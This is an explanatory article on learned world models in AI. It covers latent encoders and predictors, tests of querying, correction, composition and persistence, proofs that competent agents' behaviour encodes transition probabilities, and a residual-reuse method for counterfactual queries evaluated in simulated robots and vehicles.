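# Whether learned world models can be queried, corrected and combined, and how long what they hold persists

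## What a learned world model is and what is asked of it

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will develop, usually given an agent's action. It learns from video or from logs of an agent's actions and their results, rather than from rules written by hand, as in a physics engine or a video game. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. In *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), Wang, Deng and colleagues date modern world models to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined a network that compresses images into short vectors, a second network that predicts the next vector, and a simple controller that learned to act inside the resulting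 simulation.

World models are attractive partly for safety, since a robot can try an action in the model before trying it on a real staircase. They also reduce relearning, because knowledge of how the environment responds to actions stays valid when the goal changes, whereas an agent that learns only by trial and reward has to start again. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) bases much of its case for world models on this kind of reuse. Experiments have to establish whether trained networks make such reuse possible, and the answer depends on exactly what the networks are required to do.

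### An encoder and a predictor

An agent never has the full state of its environment in hand. It has observations, such as camera frames and joint angles. A world model therefore needs two mappings. The encoder E turns an observation o into a latent state z, a vector of numbers that summarises the situation. The predictor F takes the latent state and an action a, and returns an estimate of the latent state one step later:

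zₜ = E(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. Feeding ẑₜ₊₁ and another action into F gives ẑₜ₊₂, and repeating this for any number of steps produces a chain of predictions called a rollout. Errors tend to grow with the length of the rollout because each step starts from the previous prediction.

One observation is seldom enough to determine the state of the world. A closed box, for example, looks the same whether or not there is a ball inside. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) therefore defines the encoder as a function of the whole history, zₜ = E(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). It defines the predictor as a probability distribution over next states because the same action can have different outcomes.

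What z retains depends on how engineers train the network. If they required only that F(zₜ, aₜ) match the encoding of the next observation, E could map every observation to the same vector and F could always predict that vector. This would meet the requirement perfectly, but z would hold no information about the world. Practical designs therefore add a requirement that forces information into z, and the choice of requirement largely determines which facts about the world z keeps.

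### Four kinds of world model

The first kind developed alongside reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) carries a memory vector from step to step, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and predicts zₜ from hₜ before the observation arrives. Training requires h and z together to reproduce the image and the reward. A separate network then learns to act from short rollouts in latent space, without contact with the environment during them. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) does not reconstruct images. Its encoder and predictor have almost exactly the plain form above, and z has to support predictions of the reward and of the total reward still to come. To act, the agent samples many short sequences of actions, rolls each one out in latent space, shifts its sampling towards the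 sequences that score best, executes one action and starts again. This works well for control, but if no reward ever depended on where a ball was, training would not require z to encode the ball's position.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also predicts latent states instead of pixels, but it needs no rewards. It is trained on two parts of the same video, x and y, such as the visible part and a hidden part, or the present and the future. Training minimises the distance between G(E(x), c) and E(y), where E is the encoder, G is the predictor and c is side information, such as which part is missing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who proposed the design, argues that predicting every pixel wastes capacity on texture and lighting. Without an action in c, a JEPA can only continue a recording, but when c includes one, as in the robot version of Meta's V-JEPA 2, the JEPA is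 an encoder and predictor of the kind described above.

Video world models output frames, which a user steers with camera moves, text or a game controller. For Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an encoder and a predictor on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, so that a person with mouse and keyboard can play inside the predictions. When they kept the action labels for only 100 hours, the network still achieved 85 per cent of the gain from full labelling on one measure of frame accuracy and all of it on another. This suggests that such a model can get most of its knowledge from video with no record of actions. Unlike the first kind of model, video generators usually lack the explicit state that model-based reinforcement learning relies on, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World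 Models* (2026) points out. Much of their record of past events is only in the earlier frames that the network reads.

Some networks may contain a world model even though nobody trained them as simulators. Candidates include a language model that predicts the next move in game transcripts and a policy (a network that maps observations to actions). These networks have no separate F that an investigator could run. Angjoo Kanazawa of Berkeley told Scientific American, in *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, that large language models already have a very good world model and that researchers do not understand how it works. Kim is stricter, and counts a sequence model only if its hidden state can be used to evaluate actions that the recordings do not show, since otherwise it may merely imitate the recorded behaviour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World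 Model"?* (2025) offers formal definitions of "learned", "emergent", "causal" and "nontrivial", as a checklist for experimenters who claim that a network has learned a world model.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as world models. World Labs includes systems that render video, while *OpenWorldLib* (2026) excludes plain text-to-video generation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, uses the term only for internal representations that are "persistent, stable, updatable".

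### A ball, a box and four demands

A household robot with a camera might watch a person put a ball in a box and carry the box into the next room. We could then require its world model to answer queries, take corrections, combine what it has learned and keep track of the ball.

A user can ask a learned world model where the ball is only if there is a way to read the answer from it. Often there is none, because a latent state is a list of unlabelled numbers. Wang and colleagues examined 163 papers that built world models and found that only 6 offered an interface through which a user could read out the state of objects or physical parameters while the model was running. They counted interfaces, so their result doesn't show what information the networks hold. To find that out, an investigator can train a probe (a small classifier that reads a fact from the latent state), have the model generate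 a view of the next room, or watch where a robot that uses the model goes to fetch the ball. These methods may give different answers.

A harder query follows. What if the person had tipped the box? Three questions are easy to confuse here. A prediction says what will probably happen next, given what the robot has seen: the person comes back with empty hands. An interventional query asks what would happen if someone took a given action, averaged over whatever is unknown: if the robot tips a box like this one, how often does a ball roll out? A counterfactual query asks what would have happened in this one event had the action differed and all else, hidden disturbances included, stayed the same: this ball, this loose lid, this carrier, but a tipped box. Oh illustrates the last two with a headache, by asking whether aspirin will cure it and, afterwards, whether it was the aspirin that did. (They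 also differ formally, in what it takes to answer them.)

If people in the training footage only ever tip boxes after emptying them, a network could predict the footage very well and still associate tipping with nothing falling out. Kim's general proposition is that accurately predicting passively recorded events is not enough to determine what would happen under other actions, unless the data include interventions or the designer adds causal assumptions.

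Now the box turns out to have a hole. Correction means changing the trained model's predictions to fit this. The model should now predict that the ball may lie somewhere along the corridor and that a second ball in the same box would probably fall out too, but it should still predict that intact boxes hold their contents. A correction can therefore fail by changing too few predictions or too many. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a broader reason why correction matters. Physical systems keep changing, and the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in a fixed body of training data. Kanazawa, speaking of language models with vision, called continual updating from a stream of input a big open problem.

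The third demand is composition, which means combining things the model learned separately. Suppose the robot's model learned "open drawer" from one set of recordings and "place ball" from another, and no recording shows a ball going into a drawer. Joining the two takes more than running one prediction after the other, because the drawer must still be open when the ball arrives, and a hand holding a ball may be unable to pull a handle. Hafner and colleagues ran a modest test of composition on Dreamer 4. They supplied action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape and showed two other regions of the game, with different terrain and colours, in unlabelled video. In those regions the model reached 76 per cent of the gain from full labelling on one measure of frame accuracy and 80 per cent on the other. What it learned about actions therefore carried over to regions it had seen only without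 action labels. But the measures compare frames over 16 steps, so they do not show that the model can combine two skills.

The last demand is persistence, which means that the model retains the ball's location while nobody sees the ball. The first query already involves persistence. If the robot answers wrongly once the box has left the room, the model may have lost the ball's location, or it may still hold it in a form that the question did not retrieve. A good experiment has to distinguish these two cases.

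### How long, and where

Persistence covers three different spans. The first is an unobserved stretch, such as a minute when the box is out of sight while the robot stays on. The second is the break before a new session, such as when someone switches the robot off at night and on again in the morning. The third is further training. For example, after engineers spend a month training the network to fold laundry, it may or may not still predict that balls stay in closed boxes. Losing an earlier ability this way is called forgetting. Success over one span implies little about the others, since the information may be stored in different places.

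A world model can hold information in its context, the past frames and actions it uses to make predictions. The context keeps this information exactly, but only for a short time. Dreamer 4's context covers 9.6 seconds of play, against 0.8 to 1.6 seconds for the earlier Minecraft models in Hafner and colleagues' comparison. With a context as long as Dreamer 4's and no other memory, the robot would lose track of the ball about ten seconds after the box left the room.

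A latent state that the network updates at every step, such as the memory vector in DreamerV3, has no fixed limit on how long it can keep information. But any update can overwrite something, and the vector normally resets when a new session starts unless someone saves it. The network's weights persist between sessions. They hold what many training examples had in common, such as the fact that closed boxes keep their contents, but not the position of this particular ball unless someone trains the network on that afternoon's footage. Further training changes them, which is why forgetting is mainly a problem of weights.

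That leaves an external store, such as a bank of old frames or a map of the house, which the system writes to and reads from. The store can outlast the context, the session and the training run. But it has to return the right entry, and Kim warns that retrieval can return stale information. For example, a stored frame that shows the ball in the box is little help once the ball has dropped through the hole.

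Correcting a world model runs into the same limits. If information about the hole is only in the model's context, it is lost when the context is gone. Retraining makes the correction last but may disrupt predictions about every other box.

### Why convincing video settles little

Many people encounter world models through video clips, which can be very good. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) uses the term "visual conflation" for the assumption that a model that produces realistic video must have learned physical and causal dynamics. A clip shows one plausible continuation, but many different continuations can be plausible. World Labs writes that a renderer produces "what a viewer would see, not what is". If the robot's model generates a realistic next room with a ball in a box on the table, the ball may be there because boxes in the training footage often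 contained balls.

Testing each of these abilities requires a comparison that a single clip can't provide. To test a query about actions, one has to change the action and check whether the predicted future changes in the right way. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a video generator can do well on Fréchet video distance, a standard score of how closely generated clips resemble real ones as a group, without taking actions as input. Testing correction requires predictions from before and after the model receives new information. Testing composition requires evidence that the combination was not already in the training data, and testing persistence requires the camera to turn away and come back. Scientific American describes a familiar failure of persistence, in which each frame may look fine on its own: a dog runs behind a love seat, its collar vanishes, and when the camera pans back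 the love seat has become a sofa.

The Minecraft comparison shows that a world model can generate plausible frames and still respond wrongly to actions. Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside several world models. The player completed 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model, and 14 in Dreamer 4. Building tasks failed in Oasis because, after the player had placed a few blocks, the model filled in large structures that nobody had built. These structures looked typical of Minecraft but did not follow from the player's actions. The test is small, and Dreamer 4's developers ran it themselves, but it measures how well a model responds to actions, which the look of the frames does not show.

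Video can still be useful evidence. If a model shows the same unusual object after the camera has turned away for a long time, and neither chance nor what the model usually generates can explain the match, then the information was somewhere in the system. Poor pictures are weak evidence against a model, because TD-MPC2 generates no pictures and its agents plan with it successfully.

Researchers have therefore looked for stronger evidence. Some prove theorems about what a capable agent's behaviour must encode, or about which what-if questions can be answered from its training. Others read and alter internal states, or use games and maps whose rules are fully known, so they can check every answer. Look-away tests measure persistence in video models, and developers report on persistence in their deployed systems. Planning experiments test whether predictions are good enough to act on. The most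 direct tests of correction and composition change the environment after training, or require combinations absent from training.

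## Proofs that a capable agent's behaviour encodes a model of its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks with several steps, anyone who can set it tasks and watch its choices can reconstruct how its environment responds to actions, without inspecting the network. This limits how far one can take the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that an agent in constant contact with it could do without an internal one. Many later systems had seemed to support Brooks, since they map observations straight to actions and nobody trains them to predict anything.

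A well-known earlier version of this idea is Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the regulator acts deterministically, which would also be true of a thermostat stuck on one setting. To avoid the same objection, their own theorem has to yield actual predictions.

### What the theorem assumes

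The environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. For each state s and action a, there is a probability p that the next state will be s′. The paper counts any approximation of these probabilities with bounded error as a world model. The agent sees the full state, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The household robot's world would qualify only if its boxes were transparent and never developed holes, and the robot could always put the ball back.

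A goal is a chain of sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in that state at the next step", that the agent must meet in order. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the chain. A composite goal offers several chains, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

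The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far. Its competence is measured by a failure rate δ, which means that for every composite goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. This definition assumes nothing about the agent's architecture, training or beliefs.

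Under these assumptions the policy alone determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and n is large. An agent that fails less often, or handles longer chains, must therefore encode a more accurate model.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose tipping a certain box makes the ball roll out with probability 0.7. To recover this number from the robot's behaviour, an investigator would follow these steps.

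1. The investigator fixes a number of attempts N and a threshold k. The robot must tip the box N times, putting the ball back whenever it falls out.
2. The robot gets a choice between two goals. It may begin with the action "tip", in which case the ball must fall out at most k times, or begin with "wait", in which case the ball must fall out more than k times. The opening action serves only to show which goal the robot is pursuing.
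3. The investigator raises k from 0 upwards and notes the value k* at which the robot first prefers "at most k".
4. The estimate is k*/N.

This works because the robot has no influence on the count once it has chosen. It can always get back to the box, and there is no deadline, so the best possible chance of meeting either goal depends on p alone and follows the binomial distribution. For ten attempts and p = 0.7, the chances near the threshold are:

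| k | At most k | More than k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

When δ = 0.2, the robot must choose an option with at least 80 per cent of the better option's chance of success. At k = 6, "at most 6" offers only 54 per cent of the better chance, so the robot must choose "more than 6". At k = 7, by the same reasoning, it must choose "at most 7". The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, since a flawless agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21 (one opening action, plus two sub-goals for each attempt), for which the theorem guarantees an error of no more than 0.16.

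A less competent robot, with δ = 0.5, may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts narrow the range again. With a hundred tips and δ = 0.2, the robot must switch at 69, 70 or 71, which keeps the error well within the guaranteed bound of 0.05.

The guarantee is less informative for rare events. If the ball fell out only once in a hundred tips, the error bound for a hundred attempts and δ = 0.2 would be about 0.011. That is larger than the probability of 0.01, so a competent agent could treat the event as impossible.

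### A test with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. The queries used a simpler choice than the one above, between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and then stayed there. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. Deeper goals evidently make the extracted model more accurate, but only up to a limit set by what the agent has learned about the environment.

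These errors are larger than they look. The probabilities of 20 possible next states must sum to one, so they average 0.05, and if the reported mean covers all of them, guessing zero for every state would give a mean error of 0.05. The extraction's success outside the theorem's guarantee is more encouraging. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee applied to none of them, but the extraction still worked because their average failure rate was low.

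But each of these agents planned with an explicit table of transition probabilities that it had learned from its random steps. The extraction algorithm had no access to this table, so the experiment was a fair test of the algorithm. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without a predictor also acquires a model, so only the proof supports that claim.

### Agents with narrower goals

For goals of depth 1, the denominator in the bound is zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove that no algorithm could restore the guarantee for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. The robot would prefer tipping the box to shaking it if tipping worked seven times in ten and shaking worked twice, but also if tipping worked nine times and shaking eight. The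 formal argument uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so optimal behaviour is consistent with any value between 0 and 1. Such an agent may well contain a world model, but its success isn't evidence that it does.

An agent with only one goal need not encode a detailed model of its world in its behaviour, even if it looks further ahead. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that learning the optimal policy for a single reward-maximising task gives an observer a fixed amount of information about the environment, equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, each a real number. A robot that only fetches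 balls, however well, therefore need not reveal much about its house. Behaviour has to encode a detailed model when the agent has a variety of goals.

### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often act at random to some degree and seldom see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. For a randomising agent, the investigator looks for the threshold at which "at most k" becomes the more probable choice. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin every time would always reach at least half the best possible chance and would reveal nothing. The new bound is

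|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L/N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

For a hundred tips and δ = 0.2 this gives 0.08, compared with 0.05 in the original, so randomness makes the recovered model less accurate but doesn't prevent its recovery. Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents need to be competent on far fewer goals, only those that offer a choice between two chains, a run of successes or a run of failures. The error then shrinks in proportion to log N/N.

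The extension to hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, so that it could never tell where it was. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually tip the box the required number of times, and only its first choice requires knowledge. Cifuentes acknowledges that the agent may achieve such a goal without being able to notice. He adds that the result fails if goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it may fail if the agent is penalised for slowness. For a ball in a closed box, the theorem therefore concerns how often tipping releases a ball. It doesn't show that the agent keeps track of whether this box contains a ball, which persistence requires.

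Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach and recover a model of what the agent will observe. They assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so that an investigator can recreate the same history and give the agent a new goal. Approximate resets also work, but they introduce a small, bounded error. The assumption is mild in a simulator but much harder to satisfy in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

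### Guarantees for single transitions

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, raise another objection, to the assumption of uniform competence. They argue that no realistic agent has the same failure rate for all goals. Suppose an agent's chance of reaching a goal is 90 per cent of the best possible chance. If it must reach that goal seven times, with a return to the start each time, its relative success drops to 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. For any imperfect agent of the kind they consider, which acts on the current state and the goal without memory, a long enough chain pushes relative success below any threshold above zero.

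This leaves the original theorem intact, because the depth n is fixed there, but it weakens a consequence that Richens and colleagues draw from it. They conclude that for any δ below 1, a large enough n yields an arbitrarily accurate model. The mathematics is right, but for an imperfect agent δ will tend to rise with n.

Lu and colleagues propose to certify one transition at a time, since an agent may know all about boxes and nothing about stairs. The investigator offers a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 occurrences in N attempts and again looks for the switch. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below one half, then

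|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

For the ball, with a hundred tips and δ = 0.01, this gives an error of at most 0.007, compared with 0.046 from the original bound. With δ = 0.2 it gives 0.078, which is worse than the original bound's 0.051. Neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, so a large δ lets the agent switch far from the right place, and further attempts do not help. The improvement therefore holds for agents that are nearly flawless on the transition in question.

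To certify a transition, however, the algorithm needs the true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or logged data, so that it can test whether this value fits the agent's choices. The method can therefore check an agent against known facts but not discover new ones. Lu and colleagues show that some outside reference is necessary, because when an agent is incompetent, one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. A robot that switches at three tips in ten may be a poor judge of a box that releases its ball 70 per cent of the time, or a good judge of one that does so 30 per cent of the time, and we cannot tell which from its choices alone.

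In a maze of 625 cells, a key and a door sat at certified transitions, and a pen and paper sat at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes but often got stuck in loops when sent to the pen and paper. Certification thus identified where the agent's plans would work. This agent, too, planned with an explicit table.

### Whether the agent uses what an investigator can recover

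A policy could consist of nothing but a table listing the right action for every combination of goal and history. Such a table could satisfy every assumption of the theorem, and an investigator could extract accurate transition probabilities from it, even though no part of it makes or uses predictions. A real network could not hold a table of that size, which is some reason to expect a more compact arrangement, but that argument is not part of the proof.

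Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it in planning or anything deeper about what the agent knows. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain", the verb in its other title, is more exact. Richens and colleagues also offer a variant of the theorem that recovers the agent's own beliefs, right or wrong, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts more or less consistently with it.

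A network's actions are a function of its internal activity, so the world model that the theorem shows they encode must also be present in that activity in some form. It may be spread over the entire network. Locating it requires probes and interventions, which can also provide evidence about whether the network uses what they find. Extraction from behaviour and probing can each miss things that the other finds. For example, extraction will fail for an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly, while a probe may still find that knowledge.

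Correction is harder still, because the extracted probabilities are a copy, and changing the copy doesn't change the agent. Suppose someone repairs the box so that the ball now falls out three times in ten. In the ten-tip choices alone, the robot's answers at k = 3, 4, 5 and 6 all have to change, and its behaviour on any other goal that involves tipping may have to change too. These are separate entries in the imaginary list, but in a network they may depend on a few shared weights or on very many, and an engineer can't learn from the proofs which to adjust.

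An agent that is competent at many tasks will not necessarily adapt by itself when its world changes. A robot could pass every test in this section and still not know what to do when the box gets a hole. The recovered probabilities are enough to answer interventional queries about single actions (counterfactual queries need more), but they generally do not show which of two things that change in the same step causes the other. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

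## Proofs and tests on what-if questions

The transition probabilities that an investigator can extract from an agent's behaviour are not enough to answer counterfactual queries. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no world model, however accurate, can answer such queries from ordinary records of actions and outcomes alone. The paper also shows that in many physical systems, combining the observed outcome with an assumption about how forces act can give an answer close to the right one.

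### Predicting, intervening and looking back

A boat chooses a heading while an invisible current pushes it. Let s be the boat's state, a its heading and ε the current. The next state is

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ)

In this notation, a prediction is the distribution P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ), which averages over the headings the usual skipper tends to choose. The answer to an interventional query is the distribution P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, do(aₜ = a′)), where "do" means someone imposes the heading a′, whatever the skipper would have chosen. The answer to a counterfactual query is the single state F(sₜ, a′, εₜ), where εₜ is the current the boat actually met.

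Records are enough to answer the interventional query if two conditions hold. First, the recorded headings must depend only on the world model's inputs and independent randomness. A skipper who steers against a current the model doesn't observe breaks this condition, because the records mix the effect of the heading with the effect of the current. Second, the records must include the headings in question. An autopilot that never turns hard leaves no evidence about hard turns. If both conditions hold, a network trained to minimise squared error learns μ(s, a), the average next state after action a in state s. The difference μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a) is the average effect of switching from a to a′, though the effect on any single occasion may differ.

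### Why more data does not help

Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden disturbance U is equally likely to take any value in that range. Under action a, the outcome is Y(a) = U. There are two candidate worlds for the other action, a′. In one, Y(a′) = U, so a value of U that gives a high outcome under a also gives a high outcome under a′. In the other, Y(a′) = 1 − U, so a value of U that gives a high outcome under a gives a low outcome under a′.

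In both worlds, each action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two sets of records have the same statistics, however many events they contain. Suppose someone takes action a and gets 0.9. Action a′ would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. Records can't show which answer is right, because each event happens under only one action. The safest guess is the midpoint, 0.5, which is also the best guess for someone who never saw the outcome.

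One might hope that a generative model could do better, since it produces whole outcomes and not only averages. Such a model draws random noise n and turns it into an outcome T_a(n). If this step is reversible, a user could work back from the observed outcome y to the noise that would have produced it, and then feed the same noise in with the other action:

T_a′( T_a⁻¹(y) )

The difficulty is that training doesn't tie a noise value under one action to the same value under another. In the example, one perfect generator returns n for both actions, and another returns n for a and 1 − n for a′. More generally, let G_a be any reshuffling of the noise values that leaves their distribution unchanged, chosen separately for each action. Replacing T_a(n) with T_a(G_a(n)) alters none of the model's predicted distributions, so it gets exactly the same score on any test that uses ordinary records. But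 the answer to the what-if question becomes

T_a′( G_a′( G_a⁻¹( T_a⁻¹(y) ) ) )

which can be quite different. The paper calls this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a change of description that leaves every observable prediction the same. It disappears only when the environment is deterministic, since there is then no noise to reshuffle.

The records don't show which result under a′ belongs to the same event as a given result under a. A simulator can supply this pairing by rewinding and running the same event twice, once under each action. Without a simulator, someone has to assume the pairing. For outcomes that are single numbers, one common assumption is that ranks stay the same, so an event in the top tenth under one action would also have been in the top tenth under the other. This assumption rules out the world with 1 − U, but ordinary records can never confirm that it is correct.

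### Adding the predicted difference to what happened

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a repair called residual reuse:

estimated outcome of a′ = observed outcome + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a)

Suppose the world model predicts that the boat will reach (10, 0) if it steers east and (0, 10) if it steers north, where the first number is metres east and the second metres north. The boat steers east and ends up at (9, −3). The estimate for north is

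(9, −3) + (0, 10) − (10, 0) = (−1, 7)

The boat finished one metre west and three metres south of where the world model predicted, so the estimate shifts the model's prediction for steering north by the same amount, from (0, 10) to (−1, 7). If there had been a mooring at (−1, 7), the estimate implies that steering north would have reached it, while the uncorrected prediction implies a miss of about three metres. The correction needs two calls to the existing predictor and no retraining.

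The rule is exact if switching actions changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the disturbance. This happens when the outcome is the sum of one part that depends on the action and another that depends on the disturbance, as with a current that is uniform across the bay. The rule then works even if several different currents could have carried the boat to the same place, because it doesn't need to identify the current. The paper also proves that this is the only rule that is exact in all such additive worlds and uses only the records and the observed outcome.

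In other worlds the error depends on how strongly the action and the disturbance interact. The paper measures this with the ratio

ρ = Var( Y(a′) − Y(a) ) / Var( Y(a′) )

The numerator is the mean squared error of residual reuse when the world model's averages are exact. The denominator is the error of the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome. Residual reuse is more accurate than that prediction when ρ is below 1 and less accurate when ρ is above 1. In the world where Y(a′) = 1 − U, ρ is 4, so residual reuse has four times the error of ignoring the outcome.

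There is a physical reason to expect small values of ρ. If propulsion and current act as separate forces, then over a short time h

sₜ₊ₕ = sₜ + h [ v(sₜ, a) + b(sₜ, ε) ] + O(h²)

Here v is the push from the engine and b the push from the current. Subtracting this expression for one heading from the same expression for another cancels b. The remaining interaction is of order h² and arises only because the two headings take the boat to slightly different places, where the current may differ. The current's own effect is of order h, so the share of the disturbance's variance that the repair leaves unexplained is of order h². Halving the duration should therefore cut that share to at most about a quarter.

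No other rule with the same information can guarantee a faster rate, even if it knows the exact distribution of outcomes for every action and duration. But the result doesn't specify how short a step has to be, and ordinary records can't determine it, because ρ depends on the pairing, which they lack. Such records can reveal some large interactions, for example when outcomes are more widely spread under one action than under another. Similar spreads don't rule out a large interaction, though, as the example with 1 − U shows.

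### Where the repair fails

A worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command violates the assumption of separate forces, because the loss grows with the command. The interaction is then of order h, the same as the disturbance's own effect, so shorter steps do not make it smaller relative to that effect. In a simulated robot hand, the researchers gradually changed a fault from a fixed offset into one that scales the command. The ratio ρ rose from 0.03 to 0.50 at the halfway point and 2.01 at the end. Because they used averages from the simulator itself, a better-trained network would not have prevented the failure.

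Contacts cause trouble for a different reason. In a task where a pusher may or may not touch a block, ρ for the block's velocities was between 1.5 and 1.9. The household robot's box is a similar case. Suppose the robot carried the box level and the ball stayed in, and that tipping such a box releases the ball seven times in ten. With 0 for "stayed in" and 1 for "fell out", the repair gives 0 + 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, which is the same as the interventional answer. Carrying the box level gives no evidence about whether the lid was loose, and in any case the true counterfactual answer must be 0 or 1.

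The third kind of failure comes from how the model describes the state. For an underwater vehicle, ρ was 0 when the experimenters measured the sine of its pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and 1.67 when they measured the cosine, although the physics was identical. The cosine is the same for nose up and nose down, and a representation that gives two such situations the same value can't show which way the disturbance pushed.

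A current that varies from place to place weakens the repair only gradually. In the boat simulation, ρ was 0.000002 when the shortest waves in the current were 1,000 boat lengths long, 0.08 at 5 boat lengths and 0.49 at 1.25. Variation over time made almost no difference, because within a single step the boat meets the current at the same moments whatever its heading.

### Tests in simulators

*Counterfactual World Models* tests residual reuse on rendered simulators, including the robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm, a device that carries a glass of liquid, and the underwater vehicle. Each world model is a JEPA made up of a published image encoder, left unchanged, and a predictor trained on about 8,000 short episodes with one recorded outcome per action. For the evaluation only, the experimenters rewound the simulator and replayed each event with the same disturbance but three other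 actions.

They read positions and joint angles from the latent states with a probe and applied the repair to those numbers. The score is R², the share of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explain. A score of 100 per cent is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and negative scores are worse than that. On the first four simulators, with three encoders, the results were:

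| Source of the answer | Counterfactual R² |
|---|---|
| Observed outcome, unchanged | 7–44% |
| World model without the outcome | 38–46% |
| True simulator without the outcome | 49–51% |
| World model with residual reuse | 86–96% |

The true simulator does poorly because it has no information about which disturbance occurred and has to average over all of them. The repaired model does better even though it models the dynamics less accurately, so its advantage must come from the outcome it is given. When the experimenters swapped in an outcome from the same starting state under a different disturbance, R² fell to between −15 and 6 per cent.

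The size of the gain depends partly on how the experimenters tuned the simulators. They made the disturbance cause about half of the variance, and a weaker disturbance would leave less to gain. On the underwater vehicle, the repair reached only 71–74 per cent with the standard amount of data, and 90–94 per cent with sixteen times as much. The repair also failed where the theory predicts it would. With the fault that scales the command, applying the repair to the robot hand's latent states gave 6–11 per cent, while the same world models reached 41–42 per cent without it. The experimenters ran all of these tests in simulation, with faults they chose themselves.

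Applying the repair directly to latent states is useful because it requires no labelled positions or angles. This version reached 73–94 per cent on the four main simulators, but only 46–53 per cent on the underwater vehicle with the standard data, about the same as the true simulator without the outcome.

A further experiment tested whether better answers lead to better choices. After watching one action and its result, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a given goal in that same event. The experimenters then replayed the event with the chosen command. Planners with residual reuse succeeded in 35–69 per cent of events, compared with 9–25 per cent for the world model alone and 14–23 per cent for a planner that used the true simulator without seeing the outcome. A planner that also knew the disturbance always succeeded, so every goal was reachable. This kind of planning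 relies on a known outcome, but a robot normally has to plan before it has one.

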